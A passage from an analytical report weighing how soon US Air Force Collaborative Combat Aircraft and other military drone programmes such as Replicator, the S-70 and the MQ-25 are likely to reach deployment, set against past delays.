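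An Air Force speaker in Aerospace America said the CCAs went from design to first production in under three years, while traditional aircraft often take 15 to 20 years. The longer figure runs to initial fielding, so a fair comparison will have to wait until a squadron has its CCAs.

The table best supports early deployment dates for simple weapons. Russia's V2U went from a public showing in September 2024 to combat in February 2025, and no other entry has reached the top rung. LUCAS also entered combat quickly, but as a one-way attack drone without its swarm software. Armies can field such drones quickly because each one needs to work only once and nobody has to fly beside it.

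The case for late dates rests on the record of programmes whose deadlines have passed. Two of those in the table, Replicator and the S-70, promised weapons in quantity, and both missed their deadlines. The sample is small, and both had problems that the CCAs lack. Replicator had no permanent budget or home in the armed forces, and the S-70 never had more than a handful of prototypes. But the MQ-25 had steady support and an experienced manufacturer, and is still two and a half years late. If the CCAs slipped by as much from the end of 2029, they would reach IOC in mid-2032, when Meink wants hundreds more in service.

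The case for expecting delays is weaker for first deliveries, because production has started and a delivery counts once an ordinary squadron has a few aircraft. It is strongest for the planned 500 aircraft, which depend on several years of funding that Congress has not approved and a production rate that neither company has reached.
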